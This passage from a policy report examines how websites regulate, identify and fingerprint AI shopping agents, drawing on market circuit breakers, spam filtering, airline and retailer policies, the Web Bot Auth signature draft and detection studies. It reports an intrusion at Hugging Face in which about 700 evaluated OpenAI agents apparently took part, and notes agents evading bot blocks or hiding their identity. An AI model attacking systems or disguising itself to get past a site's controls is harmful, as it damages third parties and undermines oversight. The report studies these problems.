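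The SEC made the system permanent in 2019 after finding that it dealt effectively with extreme price movements. The exchanges now want to extend it to overnight trading, with wider bands of 20%. They acknowledge in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) that the bands may to some degree stop prices from adjusting properly, but they think the protection is worth it.

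Pauses can also add to the confusion. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most actively traded US share product fell by more than 5% before the market opened that day. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day and cites SEC research finding that trading regulations and opening procedures had made the situation worse. The choice of trigger also matters. In the pilot for *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, the rational trading agents caused the largest price swings but not the longest-lasting stress, so a rule against all large swings could suppress useful trading. Similarly, a bicycle forum that froze whenever activity jumped would shut down on the day of a big race.

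*From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats algorithmic trading as a precedent for governing AI, and describes controls that work at several speeds: circuit breakers within milliseconds, risk reviews every day and governance updates every quarter. This partly answers Rohde's complaint about tempo, since people can set a limit slowly and software can then apply it at once. But the exchanges took 11 months after the flash crash to file their plan for price bands, and the SEC took more than another year to approve it.

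### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Every order on an exchange arrives under an identifier that belongs to a known member, while the bicycle forum has only a username and an email address. Agents that sign their requests cryptographically could narrow this gap, but the forum would be relying on them to identify themselves voluntarily, which an exchange doesn't have to do.

Orders also have a fixed format, with a security, a quantity and usually a price. Software can easily check whether a quantity is over a limit, whereas no single number determines whether a post is spam. Tang and Saadé (2026) argue in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that older trading bots had fixed objectives and a narrow range of actions that their operators defined in advance. An observer could therefore mostly list what those bots might do and how they might fail, but nobody can do that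 for an AI agent.

This difference matters less for shopping than for speech. A purchase on eBay has a price, a quantity and an account, so a cap on an agent's daily spending is about as easy to check as a broker's capital limit. It is harder to check whether an agent's message to a seller is fraudulent, because that depends on what the message means and whether it is true.

Finally, the market access rule is legally binding. It covers trading on every US stock exchange, which makes it harder for customers to avoid the checks by going elsewhere, and the SEC can punish brokers who neglect them. A platform that introduces strict checks on its own may lose customers to a more lenient rival. According to *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, cryptocurrency exchanges largely lack tools such as trading pauses and limits on borrowing by small investors, which suggests that trading venues don't necessarily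 adopt these safeguards voluntarily.

### Email spam as a second precedent

Email had none of these advantages. Anyone could write to anyone without registering with the recipient's provider, and a sender could easily forge the "from" address. Providers responded with filters that sort messages by their wording, links and sender's record, and later added ways to verify which domain a message comes from. Spam never stopped, but most people can still use their inboxes.

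Filters work partly by making spam less profitable. Suppose it costs €50 to send a million messages, one message in 100,000 leads to a sale, and each sale brings in €20. The spammer makes ten sales and a profit of €150. If a filter blocks 90% of the messages, the spammer makes one sale and loses €30. But a fraudster who can take €5,000 from a single victim will still profit from the messages that get through.

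Spam filtering also harms people who don't send spam. Genuine messages end up in junk folders, often without the sender finding out. Small organisations that run their own mail servers can struggle to get their messages accepted because they have little sending history, which pushes them towards the large providers. Those providers then decide, in practice, what counts as acceptable mail. Filters also need constant updating because spammers adapt to each new one. If AI lets spammers word every message differently, filters will have to rely more on the sender's record, which will put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, including legitimate new agents.

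## The case that platforms should not decide alone

Spam filtering gave a few large email providers the power to decide whose messages arrive. Shops, airlines and banks now have much the same power over AI agents, and some critics worry about that more than about whether enforcement works. They accept that a platform can often keep an agent out, but they doubt that it should decide alone, because the decision also affects the agent's user.

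### Who objects, and to what

Several of these critics took Perplexity's side when Amazon sued it over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon. They include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the two organisations filed together, argues that a service acting at a user's request and with the user's consent "stands in the user's shoes". The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which carries criminal penalties. If a company could trigger that law just by sending a letter of objection, the ACLU warns, platforms would have "free rein to decide, on any basis, who can collect and use data". (The phrase comes from an earlier ruling about LinkedIn.)

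Most of the brief concerns journalists and researchers rather than shoppers. Meta threatened legal action against researchers at New York University who had asked Facebook users to share the political ads they saw. The brief also cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that researchers had changed, delayed or cancelled more than 100 studies of X. These cases didn't involve shopping agents, but an agent that collects prices for a reporter works much like one that collects them for a customer. A shop accused of faking its discounts would have an obvious reason to refuse the reporter's agent.

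Agent vendors make a more commercial version of the argument. Meta says that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it, according to Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. Some legal scholars want agents to owe their users loyalty, much as lawyers do to clients. That duty would do little for users if shops could admit only the agents that suited them.

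These groups don't all want the same thing. The civil-liberties organisations mostly object to the legal penalty for defying a platform's refusal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026) complains that a company could make researchers' work a crime as well as ban them from its site. Meta would rather negotiate with the businesses that block it, which would leave the decision to two companies instead of one, but still not to the user.

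### Shops that compete with the agents they block

A shop that sells advertising loses ad views when an agent goes straight to the cheapest bicycle chain without looking at sponsored products. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* describes Amazon's $56 billion advertising business, which depends on people browsing its site. Amazon also has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus. When it asked rivals' bots to stay away in 2025, it was shutting out possible competitors while testing Buy for Me, an agent that buys goods from other companies' websites.

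A shop's incentive to block agents depends on how many of the agents' users would come back to buy for themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop earns €3 in commission on each sale and another €1 from advertising if the customer browses in person. An agent's purchase brings in only the €3. If the shop blocks agents and 80% of their users return, it earns an average of €3.20 per user, more than the €3 it would earn by letting the agents in. If only half return, it earns €2. The break-even point is 75%. A shop that people find hard to replace therefore gains from a block that would hurt a smaller one.

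Airlines have a similar motive, since they already deal with search engines, comparison sites and travel agencies. Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying "I don't want to create another middleman". JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines partly fear that AI intermediaries will eventually ask to be paid, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*.

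St. George's worry is also a reason to be careful about trusting agent vendors. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and a company whose agent chooses where millions of people shop could favour the shops that pay it. A platform's stated reasons for blocking agents can still be true even if it has a conflict of interest. JPMorgan Chase has no sponsored product listings to protect, yet it also blocks agents from customer accounts.

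### The platforms' reply

The platforms' best reply is that an agent that logs in with a customer's password can generally do anything the customer can. On JPMorgan Chase's October earnings call, chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum said that some agents move money using shared passwords and data read off the bank's pages. He called these methods "not secure" and warned that customers who hand over their passwords could be responsible for what the agent does, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. United gives similar reasons in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, citing unintended purchases, account changes and frequent-flyer miles spent by mistake.

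Agents also give people new ways to abuse shops. Infobae's *Muse, el asistente de compras con IA de Meta* (2026) describes a trick at The RealReal, which resells designer goods. A user could have Meta's agent, Muse, hold an item by repeatedly adding it to a shopping cart. The company updated its defences after The Verge reported this. eBay says it sometimes restricts agents because they extract data without permission or because someone uses the data to train AI models.

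Server load is a weaker reason at present, judging by orders. Uber completed four rides booked through outside assistants in the third quarter of 2026, Infobae reports, and DoorDash handled "several hundred" orders placed that way, compared with 993 million orders in its latest quarter. If "several hundred" means 500, that is about one order in two million. But orders understate the load, because an agent may run dozens of searches before buying anything. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, told CBS News that flight searches cost airlines money, and the restaurant-booking service Resy also cites the strain on its systems, according to Inc. Russia.

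A shop usually has no contract with the company that supplies the agent, so it can't rely on that company to cover its losses when an order goes wrong. Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) deal with this by treating an approved agent's purchases as the customer's own and disclaiming responsibility for the agent's conduct. Some steps may still need a person. United passengers must declare at check-in that their bags contain no prohibited items, such as explosives, and the airline doubts that an agent can make that declaration for them.

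The News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, argues that only a site's owner can authorise access to it, because subscriptions and advertising depend on keeping bots out.

Most of these concerns are better reasons to set conditions on agents than to admit only a platform's business partners. A shop worried about server load could limit searches per hour, and one worried about mistaken orders could cap spending. A bank has a stronger case for refusing agents, because one bad transfer may cost more than many mistaken shop orders.

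### Who could get in during 2026

By November 2026, an agent could buy from some large retailers but not others, and the reasons varied as much as the rules.

| Platform | Policy on outside agents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them from browsing and buying | Infobae |
| Booking.com | Requires prior permission; may block users suspected of using unapproved voice assistants | Inc. Russia |
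| Delta | Offers no integration that lets them book flights on its website | Engadget |
| eBay | Bars them from placing orders without permission; restricts browsing in some cases | Maruccia; Infobae |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from customer accounts | Infobae |
| Target | Admits only those that both the customer and Target approve | Target |
| United | Requires written permission; bars them from booking or changing tickets | Travel Noire |
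| Yelp | Admits those that pay for a data licence | Infobae |
| Shopify | Opens its catalogue of a billion listings to them | Infobae |

Target has the most detailed rules for letting agents in. Its terms of 22 March 2026 allow an approved agent to sign in, fill a cart, place orders and start returns, within limits the customer sets. The customer can withdraw this access at any time, and so can Target if it suspects fraud or sees a security risk. Inc. Russia lists the approved agents as Target's own and those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Customers can't add other agents, even ones they trust.

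United's policy, announced on 11 November, is much stricter. It bans AI agents even when a traveller supervises them and approves every click. The ban also covers bookings through travel agencies, and United says it will cancel AI agents' bookings without notice, except those that predate the policy. By contrast, Southwest lets ChatGPT users search its flights and then complete the purchase on Southwest's website.

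Delta's practice is less clear. Infobae reports that the airline prevents agents from booking, but Delta didn't confirm to TechCrunch that it deliberately blocks any. Without an integration, an agent may be unable to book through an official channel but still able to try the ordinary website.

eBay has treated some companies' bots better than others for longer than its 2026 user agreement suggests. Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) found that the robots.txt file for eBay's shopping cart turned away every automated agent except Google's shopping bot. In November 2026, Muse also stopped being able to browse eBay for at least some users, one of whom had relied on it for a daily list of watches for sale. eBay wouldn't say whether it had introduced new limits and called its approach to outside companies "selective". By 12 November access seemed inconsistent,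 according to Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*.

Many smaller sites may never decide whether to admit AI agents. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds up their delivery, changed its default settings for new domains on 15 September. The defaults now admit search crawlers but block AI agents and AI training bots on pages that carry advertising. Owners can change these settings, but someone who has just set up a bicycle forum may not know they exist. In that case, Cloudflare has in effect decided for both the forum and the agent's user.

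Shopify shows that a platform can open its checkout to AI agents and still keep control. Its checkout tools let compatible agents fill in an order and submit it once the buyer confirms, then hand back to the buyer for any identity check. But Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* make merchants' products available through "Participating Channels", run by Shopify or its partners. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst, told Modern Retail that every retailer would end up working with AI companies that had agreed to partner and refusing the rest.

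### Blocking by accident

Platforms sometimes obstruct agents they have permitted. Meta's agreement with Walmart allows Muse to buy from Walmart's site, but checks meant to confirm that a visitor is human have interrupted Muse there. Walmart says it didn't intend this. Zillow, a property site, has acknowledged that its defences against data collection sometimes catch agents it permits, Engadget reports.

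Chris Canal, who runs the AI security company EquiStamp, told The Verge that sites built these defences against bots and programs used for fraud or hacking, but that agents also trigger them. The user sees the same failure whether the site has banned the agent or mistaken it for an attacker. For example, some users found that their agents had stopped working at Cars.com and Amtrak, which could have been a policy or an accident.

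Even a fairly low error rate at each step of a purchase can make an agent too unreliable to be useful, because the errors compound. If a shop checks a permitted agent at four points and wrongly stops it 10% of the time at each, the agent completes only about 66% of its purchases (0.9⁴). Customers may tolerate that while agents are new, but they probably won't rely on one for routine shopping such as groceries.

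Broad wording causes similar problems without any technical fault. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, points out that United's language could also cover award search tools, which help travellers find seats they can pay for with miles. United's lawyers evidently saw part of the problem, because the rules exempt ordinary browsers, search indexing and accessibility tools. Walmart's rules were also confused for a time. In late 2025, weeks after agreeing to sell its goods through ChatGPT, it posted guidance that barred agents from all transactions. The file soon disappeared.

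A block can also push people to riskier sites. When Muse couldn't read eBay's pages, it sometimes sent users to outside sites that copied eBay's listings. eBay has no moderators on those sites and can't protect buyers there.

A block counts as an error only if the site permits the agent, so a platform that alone decides which agents are legitimate could publish a very low error rate while routinely blocking its customers' agents.

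### Whether a blanket ban is unfair to consumers

One way to limit a platform's discretion is to challenge the contract. Under section 62 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the business and the consumer, to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer. Balogun Harold's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's note, argues that a blanket ban on automated shopping might meet this test. (The firm specialises in investment and finance in Africa, so its view carries less weight than a consumer-law specialist's would.)

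The firm mainly argues that a total ban on agents may go further than is needed to prevent fraud and protect the system, though both are legitimate aims. Consumers can reasonably expect to browse, compare and buy efficiently, and an agent that does this for one person poses little threat to the shop. The firm also criticizes older clauses that forbid using "robots" and "data mining" to extract substantial parts of a site. An agent that buys one bicycle chain doesn't obviously do that, and courts may refuse to enforce a prohibition that doesn't clearly cover the conduct.

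Newer terms largely avoid the drafting problem. Target's and United's terms name AI agents, and eBay's address automated orders. The argument about proportion remains, but a shop can answer that its customers lose only a convenience, since they can still buy everything by hand. That answer is less convincing for someone whose disability makes the website hard to use. An exemption for accessibility tools, like the one in United's terms, would help such a customer only if it covered the agent.

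When Balogun Harold published its note in January 2026, it knew of no reported case in which a customer had formally challenged one of these clauses. A successful challenge might also have only a limited effect. The shop could no longer hold customers to the ban, which would make it harder to justify closing their accounts for using an agent. But striking out the clause wouldn't by itself oblige the shop to switch off its CAPTCHAs.

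### Whether it harms competition

The EFF argues that Amazon is trying to block tools that can steer shoppers towards its competitors. It adds that if companies can stop others from collecting their prices, comparison services lose one way of operating. On this view, a shopper who has never used an agent could still pay more because of the block.

In a competition case, the challenger would normally also need to show that the platform has enough market power for its refusal to matter, and that the refusal harms competition rather than just one company. The platform could then argue that security or fraud prevention justified the refusal. Amazon is a more plausible target than United, because a traveller can often choose another airline. Amazon would also find it awkward to explain why outside agents are too risky for its customers while its own agent shops at other companies' sites.

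Regulators have some precedent for acting against a company that uses one powerful service to help another of its services. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. But Google had ranked its rivals lower rather than refusing them entry, and US courts have generally given companies wide freedom to choose whom they do business with.

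Approved lists raise a separate competition problem among agents. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can negotiate with Target, and a large company can afford Yelp's licence. A start-up with a better agent may lack both the contacts and the money, and a university researcher almost certainly will. If every retailer makes its own list, the difficulty of getting onto enough of them could protect the biggest vendors from competition, even if each retailer has sensible reasons for its choices.

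The best-known lawsuit hasn't tested these arguments directly. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted a temporary order against Perplexity because it thought that Comet's users, rather than Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The ruling concerned the anti-hacking law, and the EFF had raised competition only as a reason to read that law narrowly. The court also noted that Amazon might have other viable claims, as the EFF acknowledges, and its reasoning about who "accesses" a computer doesn't require a shop to let an agent in.

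## Whether a platform can tell which visitors are agents, and whose

A platform can't apply any policy on AI agents unless it can tell which of its visitors are agents. How much more it needs to know depends on the policy. United's ban covers every AI agent, so the airline only has to tell agents from people. Target admits agents from a few companies, so it has to know which company supplied each one. A bank that wants to hold a customer responsible for a bad transfer has to know whose instructions the agent was following.

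A platform can learn whether a visitor is an agent, and whose, if the agent identifies itself or from the traces it leaves on the site. Agents that identify themselves are easy to deal with but uncommon. Traces can also reveal agents that don't identify themselves, but a platform that relies on traces will sometimes mistake a person for an agent.

### What agents disclose

Staufer and colleagues recorded what the vendors of 30 prominent agents had made public about identification by the end of 2025.

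| What the public documents show | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |
| A stable user agent string and published IP address ranges | 7 |
| A user agent string like Chrome's and an IP address like a home user's | 6 |
| A statement that the vendor's crawlers respect robots.txt | 6 |
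| Cryptographic signatures on web requests | 1 |

One agent can appear in several rows, so the numbers don't add up to 30. Some of the 21 may well disclose that they are AI without documenting it. But a shop writing a filter for agents has to start from what vendors publish, and they publish both a stable label and a list of addresses for only seven of the 30.

An agent that works inside its user's copy of Chrome sends Chrome's label because it is using Chrome, not necessarily to disguise itself, and some sites rely on that label to display their pages properly. Other vendors consider identification unnecessary or leave it to somebody else. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant", and so needn't follow robots.txt. Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Companies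 that sell tools for building business agents generally expect their customers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

### Whether automated visitors follow robots.txt

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the large AI companies' crawlers generally followed robots.txt, while several applications built on language models did not. It also cites a large study which found that some AI crawlers obeyed the file selectively.

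The best-known dispute concerns Perplexity. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which sells tools for blocking crawlers, reported that Perplexity was using undeclared names to fetch pages from sites that had excluded its declared crawler. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, treats the episode as a sign of how much robots.txt depends on crawlers giving honest names. He is proposing a replacement for robots.txt, so he has a reason to stress its failings.

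Fayolle and colleagues also ran a small test in which the robots.txt file on one of their test sites excluded a list of known bots. Of three simple scraping programs, only one stayed out, because it obeys robots.txt by default. The other two never requested the file. All six AI agents in the study opened the site.

It is hard to say how many of the six broke a rule. A list of known bots doesn't cover a visitor that identifies itself as Chrome, and the standard was written for crawlers. An agent that opens one page at its user's request arguably isn't a crawler. Even a vendor that wants to comply may get conflicting instructions. Chowdhury cites an audit of 14,000 websites in which robots.txt and the terms of service often contradicted each other.

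A site also can't measure compliance well from its own logs. A named crawler that stops appearing in them may have obeyed the file, or it may have returned under a different name and now look like another human visitor.

### How an agent can sign its requests

Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is meant to solve the problem of false names. The IETF develops many of the internet's technical standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Suppose a company called ExampleAgent supplies a shopping agent that has to open a page on a bicycle shop's website.

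1. ExampleAgent generates two matching keys, which are in effect very long numbers. It keeps the private key secret.
2. It publishes the other one, the public key, in a file at a standard location on its own website. This file is the key directory.
3. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of the request, including the address of the shop's site. It attaches the signature, an expiry time and the web address of the key directory.
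4. The shop's server fetches the key directory, or uses a copy it has already stored, and checks the signature with the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has changed the signed parts since.
5. The shop now has a verified web address for the visitor. It can admit, limit or block all requests that come with that address.

A shop that doesn't want to do the checking itself can leave it to a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic.

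The older ways of recognising a bot are much weaker than signatures. Anyone can copy a user agent string. Lists of IP addresses are confusing because cloud companies rent their addresses to many customers. An agent vendor that buys its own addresses may inherit a previous owner's bad reputation. A vendor could agree on a secret password with every site, as it does for an API, but that is practical only for a few partners. With signatures, ExampleAgent and the shop need no earlier contact. ExampleAgent can also replace its keys without contacting the shop, because the shop recognises its web address rather than its key.

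### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with one of ExampleAgent's private keys signed the request. The shop can therefore be fairly confident that a scraper isn't impersonating ExampleAgent, unless someone has stolen the key or copied a signed request and resent it before it expired.

A valid signature doesn't prove that ExampleAgent is an honest company, that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the purchase. A fraudster could quickly register a new domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If shops blocked that domain, the fraudster could register another. Meunier and Major accept this. They designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them across visits, and they leave each site to decide whom to trust.

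A missing signature proves even less, since people's ordinary browsing is unsigned too. A shop can ban purchases by unsigned agents, but to enforce the ban it still has to tell those agents apart from its human customers. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group is developing the standard, and its charter explicitly leaves that problem out of scope.

Vendors may also have a reason not to sign their agents' requests. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website, switched on both of Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent seven agents to carry out tasks there. Six completed the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which was in its directory of verified bots, and the researchers think it did so because Manus identified itself. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished. If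 sites mostly use identification to turn agents away, vendors that identify their agents will lose customers to those that don't. Vendors gain from signing only if sites give signed agents some benefit, such as a higher rate limit or access to the checkout.

### The state of the standard

The IETF's working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Other engineers can still change the draft, which will lapse on 5 March 2027 unless someone updates it. The group is behind the schedule in its charter, which called for it to submit the technical specifications for approval in April 2026 and the operational guidance in August.

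Some of the design is also open to debate. The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting set aside 40 minutes for the signature protocol and another 40 for an alternative. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes this alternative as a way for sites to sort wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. That would be enough for a shop worried about server load, but much less useful to one that wants to complain to the agent's vendor about a fraudulent order.

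A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let a vendor publish a description of its agent, including the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. A site could then compare the agent's behaviour with the description. But Chowdhury points out that the signature proves only who stated the agent's purpose, and the statement may be false.

Adoption has grown since the end of 2025, when ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 products that signed its requests, but it's hard to say by how much. Wang and colleagues report that many companies that sell bot detection now check signatures alongside their other methods. *web-bot-auth*, a blog post, lists Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and Vercel among the services that verify signatures and says Google is experimenting with signing, but those claims need better confirmation. Wang and colleagues name four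 products that don't sign their requests: Browser Use, Skyvern, Perplexity's Comet and the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, even though OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT Agent.

### Recognising agents that don't identify themselves

Fingerprinting doesn't need the vendor's cooperation. A site can look at how a visitor's software opens an encrypted connection, because programs differ in which encryption methods they offer and in what order. A script on the page can read the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores. The site can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

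Three research groups tested these methods on AI agents in 2026: Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis; Fayolle and colleagues in France; and Kang, Jeong and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (*Whose Agent Are You?*). Each group built its own websites, sent agents and people to them, and trained software to tell the visitors apart.

| Study | Agents | Test | Human comparison | Best result |
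|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum; 1,000 runs per agent | 56 students on their own computers | F1 score of 1.00 |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 | A form on test sites with different defences; 1,383 visits in all | The researchers, on two laptops | 99.3% accuracy |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 | Seven pages with buttons, forms and a quiz; 30 runs per agent | 30 people | 100% accuracy |

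(An F1 score combines how many of a class the software finds with how often it is right when it names that class. A perfect score is 1.)

ChatGPT Agent, Claude, Browser Use and Skyvern appear in all three studies in some form. Other agents tested include Comet, Manus, Gemini and OpenClaw. The tests required the software to name the agent, not just tell agents from people.

Fayolle and colleagues identified visitors most accurately by combining three kinds of evidence. They could name the visitor 59.6% of the time from its network address, 45.4% from the way it opened an encrypted connection, 93.1% with details of the browser, and 99.3% with all three. Their method needs only one page load, so a shop could in principle use it before the visitor clicks on anything.

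Agents that run on a vendor's servers were the easiest to recognise, because every copy runs on much the same equipment. ChatGPT Agent, for example, reported 13 processor cores, an unusual number for a laptop, in both California and France. An agent that runs on its user's machine shares the user's IP address and much of the user's browser fingerprint, so the platform has to find smaller differences between the two or wait to see what the visitor does.

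Behaviour identified agents more reliably than browser or connection details did. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' moved across the screen. The students also typed more slowly and less evenly than any agent. Behaviour alone gave an F1 score of 0.999, compared with 0.82 for browser details alone. Kang and colleagues could hardly distinguish Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT by their connections, but told them apart perfectly by what they did on the page.

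Behaviour takes time to observe. Wang and colleagues' software needed about a minute to reach its best results using both kinds of trace, and most agents finished their task within three minutes. A shop could wait that long before deciding whether to accept an order, but it couldn't use the same evidence to stop an agent from reading the first few pages. Kang and colleagues' software had an F1 score of a little over 0.6 after three requests, which is too low to justify blocking anyone.

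### How far the test results carry over

The near-perfect scores come from tests in which every kind of visitor was also in the training data. Wang and colleagues state that their software can't name an agent that was missing from that data. It also did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When they trained it on shopping and forum posts and then tested it on flight bookings, the score for behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to 0.63. Adding browser details raised it to 0.97, but those details came from the same computers in training and testing, while a real shop would have visitors using computers that weren't in the training data.

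Some of the differences Kang and colleagues found probably come from their test rather than from the agents. They asked each agent to visit seven pages in a fixed order, and four of the six agents skipped the last scenario in every run, so the software could use the pages visited as a clue to which agent was visiting. That clue would disappear on a bicycle shop's site, where customers don't follow a common list of pages.

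The human comparison groups are a bigger problem. Fayolle and colleagues compared the agents with visits they made themselves from two Linux laptops. Kang and colleagues had their 30 participants use a researcher's laptop, to protect their privacy, so the software may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. Wang and colleagues' students used their own computers, but undergraduates at one university are hardly typical of a shop's customers. None of the research teams reports testing people who navigate by keyboard or use a screen reader, and someone who never uses a mouse might look a lot like an agent.

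Agents also change. ChatGPT Agent produced several different fingerprints while Wang and colleagues were testing it, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. Even an ordinary update can make last month's detector less accurate, so the platform has to keep collecting new examples and retraining the detector.

### Why a good detector can still flag many people

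Even a very accurate detector produces a lot of false alarms when agents are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop has 100,000 sessions and 2% of them are agents. Its detector catches 99% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the humans. It therefore flags 1,980 of the 2,000 agent sessions and 980 of the 98,000 human ones, so about a third of the 2,960 flagged sessions belong to people.

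The same detector gives very different results as the share of agents changes:

| Share of sessions that are agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | People as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 198 | 998 | 83% |
| 2% | 1,980 | 980 | 33% |
| 20% | 19,800 | 800 | 4% |

Nobody seems to know what share of a typical shop's visitors are agents. Chowdhury cites Cloudflare's figure that 57.5% of requests for web pages were automated in June 2026, but that includes search engines, crawlers that collect training data and simple scripts. Shopping agents still seem rare, judging by orders. DoorDash's figures imply that roughly one in two million of its orders came through an outside assistant. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of people would flag about 20,000 of them for every order placed through an assistant.

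If 2% of sessions are agents, keeping people to 1% of the flags means wrongly flagging no more than about one human session in 4,900. The 2026 studies can't establish an error rate that low. As a rule of thumb, if a test produces no errors in *n* independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, which is about 109 of their 546 human sessions. A perfect score on those is compatible with an error rate of almost 3%, and at that rate more than half of the shop's flags would be people. Ruling out a rate above one in 4,900 would take nearly 15,000 human sessions without a mistake, and more if the same people contributed several sessions each.

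How much a flag affects the customer depends on what the shop does next. Cancelling the order would give the 980 people in the example a serious complaint, while asking them to confirm the purchase on their phones would take them only a few seconds. Reddit makes a similar compromise when it asks some suspect accounts to show that a human is behind them. A second test can also remove most of the mistakes. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, only about 10 of the 980 people will fail both. But the errors may well not be independent, since an unusual browser or way of typing could make the same person fail both tests.

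As agents become more common, a smaller share of flags are false alarms. If agents made up 20% of sessions, about 96% of the same detector's flags would be correct, but it would miss 200 agents instead of 20.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The fingerprinting studies deal with agents that shop and fill in forms. An intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, is an example of attribution when agents do serious damage. OpenAI describes it in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

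The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' hacking abilities and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The vendor identified the likely source four days after the platform's disclosure and a week after the attack ended. These dates don't show what Hugging Face suspected privately, but they fit the general pattern that a platform sees the effects on its own systems while the vendor has the records of what its agents did. Web Bot Auth would have been little help, since an intruder can leave its requests unsigned.

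In some ways this was an easy case. OpenAI was running the agents for its own purposes, so it was both the vendor and the principal, and there was no customer to identify. It also had the records and staff to investigate. If the agents had been running on a private individual's computer, using a model that anyone can download, there might have been no vendor with records to search.

### What a platform can establish

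A platform can detect an agent if it can observe its visitors for about a minute and keep its software up to date. The 2026 studies agree, and provide good evidence, that current agents behave differently from people, but they provide much weaker evidence about how many ordinary customers a detector would wrongly stop. A shop could reasonably use a detector to decide who gets an extra check, but a permanent ban needs further evidence.

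A platform can easily name an agent's vendor when the agent signs its requests, and a large platform can sometimes do so without a signature, as Amazon did when it recognised Meta's Muse. Identifying the vendors of unsigned agents is generally less reliable than the test scores suggest. The software has to choose among agents it knows, so it may mistake a new product for an old one. Even a correct name may not lead to a company that can do anything about the agent. Browser Use and Skyvern are available as open-source software, so a shop that recognises one of them knows which program is visiting but not who is running it.

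Neither signatures nor fingerprints identify the principal. The IETF group's charter rules out authenticating an agent's user, and a fingerprint can show that a visitor is using Comet but not which customer typed the request. The platform's best evidence is usually the account. An agent that buys a bicycle chain through a customer's account, with that customer's card, is fairly obviously acting for that customer, unless someone has stolen the password. On a forum that accepts any email address, the moderators may have to ask the agent's vendor whose agent it is, and the vendor may refuse to answer or not know.

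As a partial remedy, Chowdhury suggests that a service that already knows the user issue the agent a signed token, valid only for that agent, one site and a stated purpose. The site would learn that the agent is acting for a genuine subscriber, identified by a pseudonym that differs from site to site. This protects the user's privacy and still lets the site block one person rather than everyone who uses the same agent. But if the agent commits fraud, the site has to ask the issuing service who the person is.

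## What happened when platforms enforced their rules on automated accounts

In 2026, researchers recognised AI agents almost perfectly on websites they had built for the purpose. A real platform has to find automated accounts among millions of others and then act against them. The evidence on how well platforms do this comes from a few experiments, the companies' own figures and some public failures, and much of it predates the agents now on sale.

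### The eight-platform test of 2024

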